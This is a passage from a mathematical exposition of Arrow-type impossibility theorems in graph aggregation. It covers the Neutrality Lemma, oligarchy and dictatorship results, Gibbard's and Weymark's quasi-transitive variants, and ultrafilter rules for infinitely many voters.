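| (x,y) | z > x > y | y > z > x | (z,x) | (z,y) |
| (z,y) | z > y > x | y > x > z | (y,x) | (z,x) |
| (z,x) | y > z > x | x > y > z | (y,z) | (y,x) |
| (y,x) | y > x > z | x > z > y | (x,z) | (y,z) |
| (y,z) | x > y > z | z > x > y | (x,y) | (x,z) |
| (x,z) | x > z > y | z > y > x | (z,y) | (x,y) |

The first three rows show that if a coalition C can put x at least level with y against everyone else, it can also put y at least level with x against everyone else.

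The ballots in the proof of the Neutrality Lemma resemble those of field expansion in the classical proof, but the lemma's conclusion is weaker. Field expansion shows that a group that wins against unanimous opposition also wins whatever the outsiders prefer. The Neutrality Lemma shows only that if C wins one edge when its members are the only supporters, it wins every other edge under the same condition. It does not cover cases where some outsiders join C.

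### A gap in the general definition

The 2016 version defines contagiousness using distinct vertices x, y and z, but Endriss and Grandi prove the lemma for the first two patterns by setting z equal to x. The journal text has the same mismatch, and the *Errata* concerns only a claim about independence conditions in the 2012 paper. The mismatch doesn't affect Arrow's theorem, because the transitivity case uses only the last pattern, with distinct vertices.

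The mismatch matters only when there are exactly three vertices. With a fourth vertex w, the first pattern leads from (x,y) to (y,x) through (y,z), (z,w) and (w,y), and a similar sequence of edges works for the second pattern. With three vertices, the lemma can fail as stated. One counterexample is the property that a graph contains all or none of the edges (x,y), (y,z) and (z,x), and also all or none of their reverses. This property satisfies the definition by the first pattern, but a rule that decides the first three edges by majority and their reverses by unanimity preserves it without being neutral.

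### Why a third alternative is indispensable

Every step in the table starts with an edge that C already wins and uses a vertex outside it. All voters agree on how this vertex compares with one end of the edge, and transitivity then makes C win the edge between this vertex and the other end. If x and y are the only vertices, there is no such third vertex. The only other edge is (y,x), and transitivity never forces a graph that contains (x,y) to contain (y,x). The two edges can therefore have different lists of winning coalitions, as in the status quo rule.

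The status quo rule breaks down when we add a second reform t. Suppose the rule treats t just like r, so it accepts (s,r) or (s,t) if at least one voter supports that edge, but accepts (r,s) or (t,s) only if all three do. We leave open how it compares r and t.

Let voter 1 submit t > s > r, and let voters 2 and 3 submit r > t > s. All three put t above s, so the rule accepts (t,s). It also accepts (s,r), because voter 1 supports it and one supporter is enough. Transitivity then requires the rule to accept (t,r), which only voter 1 supports. So voter 1 alone wins (t,r).

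Now let voter 1 submit t > r > s, and let voters 2 and 3 submit r > s > t. The rule accepts (t,r), because voter 1's support is enough for that pair, and (r,s), because all three voters support it. Transitivity then requires (t,s), but only voter 1 supports that pair, and the rule requires all three voters to support it. The rule therefore fails to return a transitive result in one of these two profiles, however it compares the reforms.

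This does not depend on completeness. If voters compare the two reforms by majority, the status quo rule always returns a complete relation when they submit rankings. It also satisfies IIE, unanimity and groundedness, and violates only transitivity.

### Neutrality as a conclusion

Many people would accept a rule that protects the status quo, or one that gives each person more say over their own affairs than over their neighbours'. A rule that satisfies the three axioms and always returns a transitive relation cannot treat some comparisons as special in this way. Arrow does not assume neutrality, so anyone who hopes to avoid his theorem with such a rule has to give up one of the axioms or transitivity.

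According to Endriss and Grandi, writers on preference aggregation often call this spread of power the Contagion Lemma, but usually do not make its link to neutrality explicit. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* makes the link explicit and derives a version of neutrality, called strict neutrality, from unrestricted domain, IIA and unanimity. The proof is by contradiction. If strict neutrality failed, one could construct a profile of three alternatives, without ties, for which the rule returns a cycle.

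One can also assume neutrality from the start. Endriss and Grandi point out that the property to be preserved then no longer needs to be contagious, so their theorems extend to more kinds of graphs. For rankings the assumption is unnecessary.

With three voters and three alternatives, the lemma reduces the 69 billion combinations of lists to 64, because the same list must now apply to all six edges. These 64 include the majority rule, the unanimity rule and the odd-number rule. Neutrality by itself therefore does not rule out majority voting, which treats all pairs alike and still produces Condorcet's cycle.

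## Why transitive outcomes leave only oligarchies

With three voters, neutrality leaves 64 possible lists of winning coalitions, including the majority rule's. Only seven of them always give a transitive result, and all seven make the rule an oligarchy. To prove that transitivity leaves only oligarchies for any number of voters, Endriss and Grandi use a second meta-property of transitivity, which they call implicativeness.

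### Implicative properties

Roughly, a property is implicative if two edges can force a third. The exact definition uses the same side conditions as contagiousness, so we again consider only graphs that have property P, contain every edge in S⁺ and contain no edge in S⁻. P is implicative if, for some choice of S⁺ and S⁻, there are three different edges e₁, e₂ and e₃ outside both sets that meet two requirements:

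1. Every graph under consideration that contains e₁ and e₂ also contains e₃.
2. Among the graphs under consideration there is one that contains none of the three edges (E₀), one that contains only e₁ (E₁), one that contains only e₂ (E₂), one that contains e₁ and e₃ but not e₂ (E₁₃), and one that contains all three (E₁₂₃).

The second requirement is again a richness condition. For transitivity, S⁺ and S⁻ can both be empty, with e₁ = (x,y), e₂ = (y,z) and e₃ = (x,z). The first requirement is then just the definition of transitivity for x, y and z, and five rankings without ties supply the five graphs:

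| Graph | Ranking | (x,y) | (y,z) | (x,z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E₀ | z > y > x | no | no | no |
| E₁ | z > x > y | yes | no | no |
| E₂ | y > z > x | no | yes | no |
| E₁₃ | x > z > y | yes | no | yes |
| E₁₂₃ | x > y > z | yes | yes | yes |

The sixth ranking, y > x > z, has the second and third edges without the first, and the proof doesn't need it.

Contagiousness is a condition on every triple of vertices, but a property is implicative if there is at least one suitable set of three edges in the graph. A property that required transitivity for only one triple would therefore be implicative. Some properties, such as connectedness, are implicative only with the side conditions. Connectedness requires that if x has edges to both y and z, there is an edge between y and z in at least one direction. If we put (y,z) into S⁻, so that this edge is missing, then (x,y) and (x,z) together force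 (z,y).

### Two winning coalitions, and a larger one

Suppose a rule satisfies IIE, unanimity and groundedness and always returns a transitive graph. By the Neutrality Lemma, it has one list of winning coalitions for all edges between different alternatives. The structure of this list follows from two profiles.

First, take any two winning coalitions C₁ and C₂, and let the voters submit these ballots:

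| Voters | Ballot | (x,y) | (y,z) | (x,z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In both C₁ and C₂ | x > y > z | yes | yes | yes |
| Only in C₁ | z > x > y | yes | no | no |
| Only in C₂ | y > z > x | no | yes | no |
| In neither | z > y > x | no | no | no |

Exactly the members of C₁ support (x,y), and exactly the members of C₂ support (y,z), so the rule accepts both edges. By transitivity it must also accept (x,z), which only the voters in both coalitions support. By IIE, the intersection of C₁ and C₂ is therefore a winning coalition. Any two winning coalitions must have a voter in common, because otherwise the rule would accept an edge that nobody supports, which groundedness forbids.

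Second, take a winning coalition C and any larger coalition D that includes it:

| Voters | Ballot | (x,y) | (y,z) | (x,z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In C | x > y > z | yes | yes | yes |
| In D but not in C | x > z > y | yes | no | yes |
| Outside D | z > x > y | yes | no | no |

All voters support (x,y), so the rule accepts it by unanimity. The rule also accepts (y,z), because exactly the members of C support that pair and C wins. Transitivity then requires the rule to accept (x,z), whose supporters are exactly the members of D, so D wins as well.

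In other words, an accepted edge stays accepted when more individuals support it. The Neutrality Lemma does not establish this property, but it follows from transitivity, so Endriss and Grandi do not assume it as an axiom. The property rules out the odd-number rule.

For other implicative properties the proof is the same, with the five graphs from the definition in place of the rankings. Unanimity and groundedness apply to S⁺ and S⁻ as they do in the Neutrality Lemma. The 2014 version of the definition did not mention E₁₃, the graph that the voters in D but not in C submit. Endriss and Grandi added it because the oligarchy theorem depends on it.

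### Condorcet's profile again

Under majority rule with three voters, {1,2} and {2,3} are winning coalitions. Voter 2 belongs to both, voter 1 only to the first and voter 3 only to the second. The first of the two profiles above therefore has these ballots:

- Voter 1: z > x > y
- Voter 2: x > y > z
- Voter 3: y > z > x

In Condorcet's profile, voters 1 and 2 put x above y, and voters 2 and 3 put y above z. Majority rule therefore ranks x above y and y above z, so a transitive result must put x above z. Only voter 2 prefers x to z, though, and voters 1 and 3 outvote voter 2, so majority rule puts z above x and produces a cycle. The paradox arises because two majorities can have only a minority in common.

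Requiring a larger majority, short of unanimity, does not guarantee a transitive outcome. Suppose 100 voters accept an edge only if at least 99 support it. Let voter 1 submit z > x > y, voter 100 submit y > z > x, and the other 98 submit x > y > z. Then (x,y) and (y,z) each have 99 supporters, but (x,z) has 98, so the rule rejects it. The rule also rejects (z,x), which has two supporters, so the outcome is not a cycle, but it is still not transitive. Among rules that accept an edge when its supporters reach a fixed number, only the one that requires all the voters always gives a transitive outcome.

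The same argument applies to bodies in which some members have a veto. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council's substantive decisions need nine of the fifteen votes, including those of all five permanent members. If the council used this rule to compare three proposals in pairs, two winning coalitions might have only the five permanent members in common, who are too few to win alone. To guarantee a transitive result, the council would have to let the permanent members decide by themselves.

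### From filters to oligarchies

A filter is a family of sets that does not contain the empty set, contains the intersection of any two of its members, and contains every set that includes one of its members. The two profiles and groundedness show that the winning coalitions form a filter. Unanimity ensures that the family is not empty, because it makes the coalition of all voters winning. Endriss and Grandi leave this requirement out of their definition of a filter, but the next step needs it, because otherwise a rule that rejects every edge would qualify.

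By the Filter Lemma, a rule with a single list of winning coalitions is an oligarchy exactly when these coalitions form a filter. Suppose first that they form a filter. The intersection of any two winning coalitions then also wins. Since there are finitely many voters, there are finitely many winning coalitions, so the intersection of all of them, C*, wins too. C* is not empty, because the empty set never wins. Every winning coalition contains C*, and every coalition that contains C* wins, because adding voters to a winning coalition keeps it winning. The rule therefore accepts an edge exactly when all members of C* support it. Conversely, the winning coalitions of an oligarchy are those that contain all the oligarchs, and these form a filter.

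With infinitely many voters, the process of intersecting winning coalitions may never end. Suppose a rule accepts an edge if all but finitely many voters support it. The winning coalitions form a filter, and the result is transitive whenever all the ballots are. But removing any one voter from a winning coalition leaves a winning coalition, so no voter belongs to all of them and there are no oligarchs.

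These steps prove the Oligarchy Theorem. Suppose there are at least three vertices, and a rule satisfies IIE, unanimity and groundedness and preserves a property that is contagious and implicative. Then the rule is an oligarchy on the edges between different vertices. Transitivity is contagious and implicative, so the theorem applies when transitivity is the preserved property.

For transitivity, dropping groundedness adds only one rule, which accepts every edge whatever the voters submit. The Neutrality Lemma for transitivity does not need groundedness, and neither do the two profiles above. Without it, the empty coalition may win, and then every other coalition wins too, by enlargement.

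### The seven rules for three voters

Enlargement alone reduces the 64 lists for three voters to 18, which still include the majority rule. Intersection then leaves seven, one for each non-empty group of oligarchs:

| Oligarchs | Winning coalitions | Number of such rules |
|---|---|---|
| One voter, such as 1 | {1}, {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,2,3} | 3 |
| Two voters, such as 1 and 2 | {1,2}, {1,2,3} | 3 |
| All three | {1,2,3} | 1 |

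The three rules in the first row are dictatorships. With n voters there are 2ⁿ − 1 oligarchies, n of which are dictatorships. For ten voters, that makes 1,023 possible rules, including ten dictatorships.

Each oligarch can block any edge by leaving it out. In a group of two or more, no oligarch can impose an edge alone, since any other member can block it. Together, the oligarchs can impose whatever they agree on. The other voters have no influence, even if they are unanimous.

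All seven rules do preserve transitivity, so the theorem could not exclude any of them. Endriss and Grandi state the result for preorders, which are reflexive and transitive relations, or rankings that may leave some pairs uncompared. For three or more alternatives, a rule that turns preorders into preorders satisfies IIE, unanimity and groundedness if and only if it is an oligarchy. The "if" part holds for unanimity and groundedness because the oligarchs accept every edge that all voters accept and reject every edge that nobody accepts. An oligarchy satisfies IIE because whether it accepts an edge depends only on that edge's supporters, and it preserves transitivity because the edges common to several transitive graphs form a transitive graph.

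This converse does not hold for every contagious and implicative property. Suppose two voters both include all loops and the edges (x,y) and (x,z), but voter 1 adds (y,z) and voter 2 adds (z,y). Both graphs are connected in the sense defined above, but the graph of their common edges is not, because x has edges to y and z but no edge joins y and z. So if both voters are oligarchs, the rule fails to preserve connectedness.

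### Disagreement as a gap or as a tie

The proof does not depend on what an edge means. An edge from x to y can mean that x is at least as good as y, or that x is strictly better than y. In both cases, if two oligarchs rank x and y in opposite ways, the collective graph has no edge between x and y. Under the first meaning, the missing edge makes x and y incomparable, while under the second they may also be tied.

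If edges express weak preference and there is no edge between two alternatives in either direction, neither is at least as good as the other. The collective relation is then transitive but incomplete. If edges express strict preference, the missing edges mean only that neither alternative is better. We can then call x at least as good as y whenever y is not strictly better than x. This makes the relation complete by treating the two alternatives as tied, but ties may not be transitive.

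Suppose the two oligarchs submit x > y > z and z > x > y:

| Pair | Oligarch 1 | Oligarch 2 | Edge as weak preference | Edge as strict preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | x above y | x above y | x above y | x above y |
| x and z | x above z | z above x | not ranked | tie |
| y and z | y above z | z above y | not ranked | tie |

On the weak reading, (x,y) is the only edge between different alternatives, so there are no two edges to combine and the relation is transitive. On the strict reading, y ties with z and z ties with x, but x is strictly better than y, so "at least as good as" is not transitive. Strict preference is still transitive, which makes the relation quasi-transitive.

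Both results lead to the same choice, because in each one x beats y and nothing beats x or z. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, points out that when no voter has ties, the same group of oligarchs always leaves the same alternatives unbeaten, whether we treat its disagreements as gaps or as ties.

### Gibbard's and Weymark's theorems

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved the version with ties. According to Weymark's *An Introduction to Allan Gibbard’s Harvard Seminar Paper* (2014), Gibbard wrote it up for a graduate seminar that Arrow, Sen and the philosopher John Rawls taught at Harvard in 1968–69. A year later, he wrote a second paper replying to the philosopher Frederic Schick, who had proposed to avoid Arrow's theorem by giving up the transitivity of social indifference. Both papers were first published in 2014.

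Gibbard's theorem keeps Arrow's other conditions and requires the collective relation to be reflexive, complete and quasi-transitive. Under these conditions, there is a unique group of voters whose shared strict preference always prevails. When two of its members strictly disagree about a pair of alternatives, the result is a tie. Gibbard called this a liberum veto oligarchy, after the right of a single deputy in the old Polish parliament to block a decision.

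Weymark's 1984 theorem requires the collective relation to be a preorder, which he calls a quasi-ordering. A unique group's shared strict preference again prevails, but now two alternatives go unranked when two members of the group disagree about them.

If the voters' rankings have no ties, Gibbard's and Weymark's theorems both follow from the Oligarchy Theorem. The profiles in its proof use only such rankings, and for these IIA is the same as IIE. The Pareto principle implies both unanimity and groundedness, because if nobody ranks x above y, everybody ranks y above x. For Gibbard's theorem we apply the argument to the collective strict preference, and for Weymark's to the collective weak preference.

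Weymark proves both theorems for ballots with ties too, using decisive groups. By the Pareto principle, the group of all voters is decisive, so there is a smallest decisive group G. Take any profile in which at least one member of G strictly prefers x to y, and let A be the set of all members who do. If A is the whole of G, then x comes out strictly above y. Otherwise, move a third alternative w on the ballots and nothing else:

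| Voters | Position of w |
|---|---|
| A | between x and y |
| The rest of G | below x and y |
| Outsiders | above x and y |

All members of G prefer x to w, so x is strictly above w in the collective ranking. If y were strictly above x, then y would also be strictly above w, although only the members of G outside A prefer y to w. By field expansion, these members would form a decisive group smaller than G, which is impossible. So y is not strictly above x, and by IIA this also holds in the original profile. If the relation is complete, x is therefore at least as good as y, which gives Gibbard's theorem.

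For Weymark's theorem, we suppose only that y is at least as good as x. If the collective relation is fully transitive, y is still strictly above w, because x is, and the same contradiction follows. So y cannot be at least as good as x. When one oligarch prefers x and another prefers y, neither alternative can be at least as good as the other, so the pair is unranked.

These theorems constrain the outcome less than the Oligarchy Theorem does when some oligarchs are indifferent. *Arrovian Juntas* (Eisermann 2018) classifies all the rules that return preorders and satisfy unanimity and ordinary IIA, and there are many more of these than the plain oligarchies. In one example, voters 1 and 2 decide together when both have strict preferences. If voter 2 is indifferent, voter 1 decides alone. If only voter 1 is indifferent, voters 2 and 3 decide, and the two alternatives stay unranked if those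 voters disagree.

This rule satisfies IIA but violates IIE. Suppose voter 2 prefers a to b, and voter 3 prefers b to a. If voter 1 prefers a to b, the rule puts a above b. If voter 1 is indifferent, the rule leaves the pair unranked. In both cases exactly voters 1 and 2 consider a at least as good as b, so IIE would require the same decision on that edge. The count of seven rules for three voters therefore depends on IIE, or on excluding ties from the ballots.

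### The Pareto-extension rule

In 1969 Sen had already given a rule that meets Arrow's other conditions if ties need not be transitive. Under his Pareto-extension rule, x ranks strictly above y if every voter finds x at least as good as y and at least one strictly prefers x. Otherwise y ranks at least as high as x. x and y therefore tie whenever two voters have opposite strict preferences over them. All voters are oligarchs, so nobody is a dictator, and the rule treats everyone alike.

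Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, compare this rule with the strong Pareto rule, which leaves a pair unranked where Sen's rule declares a tie. Their example has three voters, who submit x > y > z, y > x > z and x > z > y:

| Rule | x and y | y and z | x and z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-extension rule | tie | tie | x above z |
| Strong Pareto rule | not ranked | not ranked | x above z |

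Majority voting would give the ranking x > y > z here, with a two-to-one majority on each of the first two pairs. Under either Pareto rule, a single dissenter can block either comparison.

Weymark characterises both rules using unrestricted domain, IIA and two further conditions. The first strengthens the Pareto principle so that x ranks above y whenever nobody prefers y and somebody prefers x, and x ranks at least as high as y whenever everyone considers x at least as good as y. The second requires the rule to treat all voters alike, which makes the whole electorate the oligarchy. Under these conditions, the Pareto-extension rule is the only rule that always returns a complete, reflexive and quasi-transitive relation, and the strong Pareto rule is the only one that always returns a preorder.

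### Is quasi-transitivity a way out?

One argument for settling for quasi-transitivity comes from Arrow's own defence of transitivity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1963 that transitivity makes collective choices independent of the path by which a group reaches them. Charles Plott made this precise in 1973. If a group divides the alternatives into smaller sets, chooses from each, and then chooses again from those selected, the final choice should not depend on the division. Plott showed that a complete and quasi-transitive relation is enough for this.

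The oligarchs from the earlier example illustrate his point. With x above y and z tied with both, the group would choose x and z from the full set. If it first chooses from {x,y} and from {y,z}, x survives from the first pair and both y and z survive from the second, and the final choice among the survivors is again x and z. Starting with {x,z} and {y,z} gives the same result. With Condorcet's cycle, the outcome depends on how the set is divided. So the benefit that Arrow sought from transitivity does not require a dictator.

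Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, trace this line of research to Sen's 1969 paper. They quote the economists Douglas Blair and Robert Pollak, who later judged that transitivity is probably the least defensible of Arrow's conditions. They also quote Sen's 1995 conclusion that arbitrary power persists in some form even without transitivity, as long as one requires some regularity, such as the absence of cycles.

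Gibbard himself calls the liberum veto oligarchy "vastly unsatisfactory" in the abstract of his seminar paper, *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014). In his reply to Schick, *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014), he finds the remaining dilemma as embarrassing as Arrow's. His reasons, quoted by Duddy and Piggins, are that a small oligarchy is undemocratic and that in a large one "social decision is paralyzed by the slightest controversy".

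The more oligarchs there are, the fewer pairs of alternatives they all agree on, and so the fewer pairs society can rank. If each oligarch is equally likely to prefer either of two alternatives, independently of the others, two oligarchs agree on half of all pairs, and ten agree on one pair in 512. Real voters' preferences are usually less independent, so they would agree more often, but larger oligarchies would still rank fewer pairs. Weymark describes a trade-off between sharing power widely and ranking as many pairs as possible.

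The usual reason for doubting that indifference is transitive is that people may be unable to notice a small difference between neighbouring options but able to notice several such differences added together. We can model this by giving each option a score and calling x strictly better than y when x's score exceeds y's by more than a fixed threshold. The resulting relation, called a semiorder, is complete and quasi-transitive, but not every quasi-transitive relation is a semiorder. Blair and Pollak proved in *Collective rationality and dictatorship* that if the collective relation must always be a semiorder, the result is Arrow's dictator again, rather than just an oligarchy.

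Semiorders are quasi-transitive, so by Gibbard's theorem the rule must be an oligarchy. Suppose there are two oligarchs and four alternatives, with the ballots x > y > z > w and z > w > x > y. The oligarchs agree only that x is above y and z is above w, so the other four pairs tie. If this outcome were a semiorder, x would lead y by more than the threshold, and z would lead w by more than the threshold. The combined score of x and z would then exceed that of y and w by more than twice the threshold. But x ties with w, and z ties with y, so the difference can be at most twice the threshold. A larger oligarchy fails in the same way if some of its members submit the first ballot and the rest submit the second, so there can be only one oligarch. The argument needs a fourth alternative because, with three, every complete quasi-transitive relation is a semiorder, so the Pareto-extension rule always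 produces semiorders.

Duddy and Piggins would rather give up completeness than transitivity, which they find more compelling. They cite the game theorist Robert Aumann, who found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal for individual preferences, and they think the case against it is, if anything, stronger for groups. When a group is split between x and z, leaving them unranked is also more accurate than calling them tied, since the group has not judged them equally good. But it gives the group no more guidance than a tie does. When no voter has ties, both approaches leave the same alternatives unbeaten and give each oligarch the same power to block a decision.

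## Why completeness leaves only a dictator

Two oligarchs who disagree about a pair leave it unranked, so a rule that must always return a complete ranking can have only one oligarch, who is then a dictator. Endriss and Grandi's proof of this result is slightly longer and uses a third meta-property, disjunctiveness. It also covers other kinds of graph and shows which step requires a finite number of voters.

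### Disjunctive properties

Roughly, a property is disjunctive if it forces a graph to contain at least one of two edges. The exact definition again considers only graphs that have property P and meet the side conditions S⁺ and S⁻. P is disjunctive if, for some choice of S⁺ and S⁻, there are two different edges e₁ and e₂ outside both sets that meet two requirements:

1. Every graph under consideration contains e₁ or e₂, or both.
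2. At least one graph under consideration contains e₁ without e₂ (E₁), and at least one contains e₂ without e₁ (E₂).

Completeness is disjunctive with no side conditions. We take e₁ = (x,y) and e₂ = (y,x), since every complete graph contains one of them. Any ranking that puts x above y can serve as E₁, and any ranking that puts y above x can serve as E₂.

The second requirement is a richness condition. Reflexivity, for example, fails it. Every reflexive graph contains at least one of the loops at x and y, but only because it contains both, so a voter who respects reflexivity cannot submit one loop without the other.

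Requiring completeness for a single suitable pair of edges is enough to leave only a dictator. Suppose a rule for a hundred alternatives satisfies the three axioms and always returns a transitive graph when the voters submit rankings. It may leave other alternatives uncompared, but it must always compare x with y. The rule is an oligarchy, and if it had two oligarchs, they could disagree about x and y and leave the pair uncompared. There is therefore only one oligarch, who also decides every other pair.

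### Either a coalition wins or everyone else does

If a rule satisfies IIE, unanimity and groundedness and always returns a transitive and complete graph, then by the Neutrality Lemma the same coalitions are winning for every edge between two different alternatives.

Let C be any coalition. Its members submit a ranking with x above y, and all other voters submit one with y above x. The collective graph must contain (x,y) or (y,x). Exactly the members of C support the first edge, and exactly the other voters support the second, so either C or its complement is a winning coalition. This feature of the list is called maximality. (In the journal version, Endriss and Grandi start the proof from a "winning" coalition, but the argument works for any coalition, and the theorem needs it for all of them.)

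For other disjunctive properties, the members of C submit E₁ and everyone else submits E₂. Unanimity and groundedness again ensure that the collective graph meets the side conditions.

The step from edges to coalitions depends on neutrality. The status quo rule, which adopts a reform only if all three voters support it, always returns a complete result for two alternatives. But neither voter 1 alone nor voters 2 and 3 together can win the edge (r,s), which puts the reform at least level with the status quo. Completeness guarantees only that one side wins the edge it supports, and under this rule the two edges have different lists of winning coalitions.

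C and its complement cannot both win, because their intersection is empty and winning coalitions are closed under intersection. So exactly one of them wins. With three voters, eight of the 64 possible lists of winning coalitions contain exactly one coalition from each complementary pair. These are the lists for the majority rule, the odd-number rule, the three dictatorships, and three rules that each do the opposite of what one voter wants unless all three agree. Only the dictatorships' lists are closed under intersection.

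A family of sets is an ultrafilter if it does not contain the empty set, contains the intersection of any two of its members, and, for every set, contains either that set or its complement. The winning coalitions meet all three conditions, so a winning coalition still wins when more voters join. If C won and a coalition D containing C did not, the complement of D would win. The complement has no voter in common with C, so the empty coalition would also win, which contradicts the first condition. The proof therefore does not need the separate profile used to show this for oligarchies, or its graph E₁₃.

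### From four voters to one

By the Ultrafilter Lemma, a rule with the same list of winning coalitions for every edge between different alternatives is a dictatorship on those edges exactly when the list is an ultrafilter. If the rule has a dictator, its winning coalitions are all those that contain the dictator, and these form an ultrafilter.

For the other direction, take a winning coalition C with at least two members and split it into two non-empty parts, A and B. By maximality, either A wins or its complement does. If the complement wins, so does its intersection with C, which is B. Either way, a smaller coalition inside C wins, and we can repeat the split until a single voter is left.

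With four voters, it might go as follows:

| Coalition known to win | Split | What the rule does | Smaller winning coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4}, by unanimity | {1,2} and {3,4} | {3,4} wins against {1,2} | {3,4} |
| {3,4} | {3} and {4} | {1,2,4} wins against {3} | {4} |

The last step uses a profile from the proof that winning coalitions are closed under intersection. Suppose voter 4 ranks x > y > z, voter 3 ranks z > x > y, and voters 1 and 2 rank y > z > x. Society ranks x above y because voters 3 and 4 do, and y above z because voters 1, 2 and 4 do. By transitivity, society must also rank x above z, which only voter 4 does.

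Voter 4 alone is now a winning coalition. The other seven coalitions that contain voter 4 also win, because adding voters to a winning coalition keeps it winning. The eight coalitions without voter 4 lose, because their complements win. An edge between different alternatives is therefore in the collective graph exactly when voter 4 supports it.

### Where a three-quarters majority fails

Suppose a rule for four voters accepts an edge only if at least three of them support it. All four together win, but the argument fails at the first split. If voters 1 and 2 put x above y, and voters 3 and 4 put y above x, each edge has only two supporters. The rule rejects both, which leaves the pair undecided and violates maximality.

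We could declare such pairs tied. As long as no ballot contains ties, this amounts to accepting every edge with at least two supporters, which always gives a complete result. But then {1,2} and {3,4} both win, although they have no member in common. If voters 1 and 2 submit z > x > y, and voters 3 and 4 submit y > z > x, then x ties with y and y ties with z. All four voters rank z above x, so z is strictly above x and the result is not transitive.

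The other quotas do no better:

| Supporters needed, out of four | Always complete? | Always transitive? |
|---|---|---|
| One | yes | no |
| Two | yes | no |
| Three | no | no |
| Four | no | yes |

Completeness requires a quota of at most half the voters, rounded up, while transitivity requires a quota of all of them. With two or more voters, no quota satisfies both.

### The Dictatorship Theorem

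These steps prove the Dictatorship Theorem. It applies when there are at least three vertices and a rule satisfies IIE, unanimity and groundedness and preserves a property that is contagious, implicative and disjunctive. Under these conditions, there is one voter whose edges between different vertices are always exactly those of the collective graph.

Endriss (2014) gives the proof on one slide of *Impossibility Theorems in Graph Aggregation*. Contagiousness gives neutrality, implicativeness gives closure under intersection, and disjunctiveness gives maximality. The property of being a transitive and complete relation has all three meta-properties, and rankings include all the graphs that the richness conditions require.

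The converse also holds. A dictatorship satisfies the three axioms, and it preserves every property because the collective graph is always one of the graphs the voters submitted. So for each property with the three meta-properties, the dictatorships are exactly the rules that satisfy the theorem's conditions.

### When neutrality is an assumption

If we assume neutrality from the start, we do not need contagiousness, and the theorem holds for every property that is implicative and disjunctive. In their 2014 conference paper, Endriss and Grandi prove this version first and then add the Neutrality Lemma to obtain the main theorem.

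The property then needs to impose very few requirements, since implicativeness needs only three suitable edges and disjunctiveness only two. For example, a property of graphs on five vertices x, y, z, u and v could impose just two requirements. A graph with the edges (x,y) and (y,z) must also contain (x,z), and every graph must contain (u,v) or (v,u). All other edges are unrestricted.

Without neutrality, three voters can preserve this property without a dictator. Voter 1 decides the edges (x,y), (y,z) and (x,z), and the majority decides all others. Every voter has at least one of (u,v) and (v,u), so at least one of these edges gets a majority. This rule satisfies IIE, unanimity and groundedness, and voter 1 is not a dictator. A neutral rule, however, must use the same family of winning coalitions for every edge. The requirement on x, y and z makes this family closed under intersection, and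 the requirement on u and v makes it maximal, so one voter decides all 20 edges between different vertices.

So neutrality is not a harmless addition here, even though it is often a reasonable one.

### Infinitely many voters

The proof that the winning coalitions form an ultrafilter works for any number of voters. Only the step that shrinks a winning coalition to a single voter, the dictator, requires the number to be finite, because with infinitely many voters the shrinking may never end.

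In 1970, Peter Fishburn showed that with infinitely many voters, some rules meet all of Arrow's conditions. Julian Blau apparently knew this by 1960 but never published his proof (Eastaugh 2023, *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*). Eisermann traces the underlying result about ultrafilters to Georges Guilbaud in 1952, and Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann gave that result its best-known form in 1972. If a rule satisfies the Pareto principle and IIA and always returns a weak order, its decisive groups form an ultrafilter, and the rule has a dictator exactly when one of these groups consists of a single voter.

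Suppose there are infinitely many voters, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The rule that accepts an edge if all but finitely many voters support it comes close to what Fishburn needed, because it is transitive and has no oligarchs. But it is not complete. If the even-numbered voters put x above y and the odd-numbered voters put y above x, the rule leaves the pair undecided. To make the rule complete, we need an ultrafilter that contains every coalition of all but finitely many voters and, for every other way of splitting the voters into two groups, exactly one of the two groups.

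Given such an ultrafilter, let x be collectively at least as good as y if the voters who find it so form a coalition in the ultrafilter. This rule meets all of Arrow's conditions:

- It is complete. If the voters who find x at least as good as y are not in the ultrafilter, the remaining voters are, and they all strictly prefer y.
- It is transitive, because the ultrafilter is closed under intersection and enlargement.
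- It satisfies the Pareto principle, because the coalition of all voters is in the ultrafilter and the empty one is not.
- It satisfies IIA, because only opinions about x and y count.
- It has no dictator. If one voter prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x, then y wins.

Eastaugh shows that every rule without a dictator that meets Arrow's other conditions must follow any preference shared by all but finitely many voters. No single voter can decide the outcome, so for each voter, the coalition of everyone else can. The intersection of finitely many such coalitions can also decide the outcome, so we can remove any finite group of voters and the remaining voters can still decide it.

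### The invisible dictator

Kirman and Sondermann nevertheless found something like a dictator in these rules. With three alternatives there are 13 weak orders, so every profile sorts the voters into at most 13 groups with identical ballots. Exactly one of these groups is in the ultrafilter. If none were, all their complements would be, and so would the intersection of those complements, which is empty. Under the rule just described, this group's shared ballot becomes the collective ranking, so the ranking always matches some voters' ballot, but which voters those are depends on the profile.

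Menon (2016), in *Differentiating Infinite Voting Populations using Ultrafilters*, constructs an "invisible dictator" by enlarging the set of voters to its Stone–Čech compactification, a space with one point for every ultrafilter. The ultrafilters that contain a one-voter coalition correspond to the real voters, and the rest are new points. Every profile extends in exactly one way to the new points, so each of them gets a ranking. The invisible dictator is the new point whose strict preferences always prevail. It meets the definition of a dictator except that it is not a member of the electorate. For voters numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, there are 2^(2^ℵ₀) new points, more than there are real numbers.

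The name is apt because these rules concentrate power heavily. They satisfy Arrow's ban on dictators but hardly address the democratic concern behind it. Suppose we sort the voters by the last two digits of their numbers. Exactly one of the hundred groups is in the ultrafilter, and it prevails even when the other 99 unanimously oppose it. If we sort by the last three digits, one group in a thousand prevails against all the rest, and the same pattern holds for any number of digits.

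### Why nobody can use such a rule

To use the rule, we would have to know which of the hundred groups wins, and nobody knows which one does. The usual proof that suitable ultrafilters exist relies on the axiom of choice, which permits infinitely many arbitrary choices without a method for making them. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026) reports the same situation for a related problem, in which voters sort objects into categories. An impossibility theorem holds there if and only if the electorate is finite, and the rule that escapes it cannot be explicitly defined.

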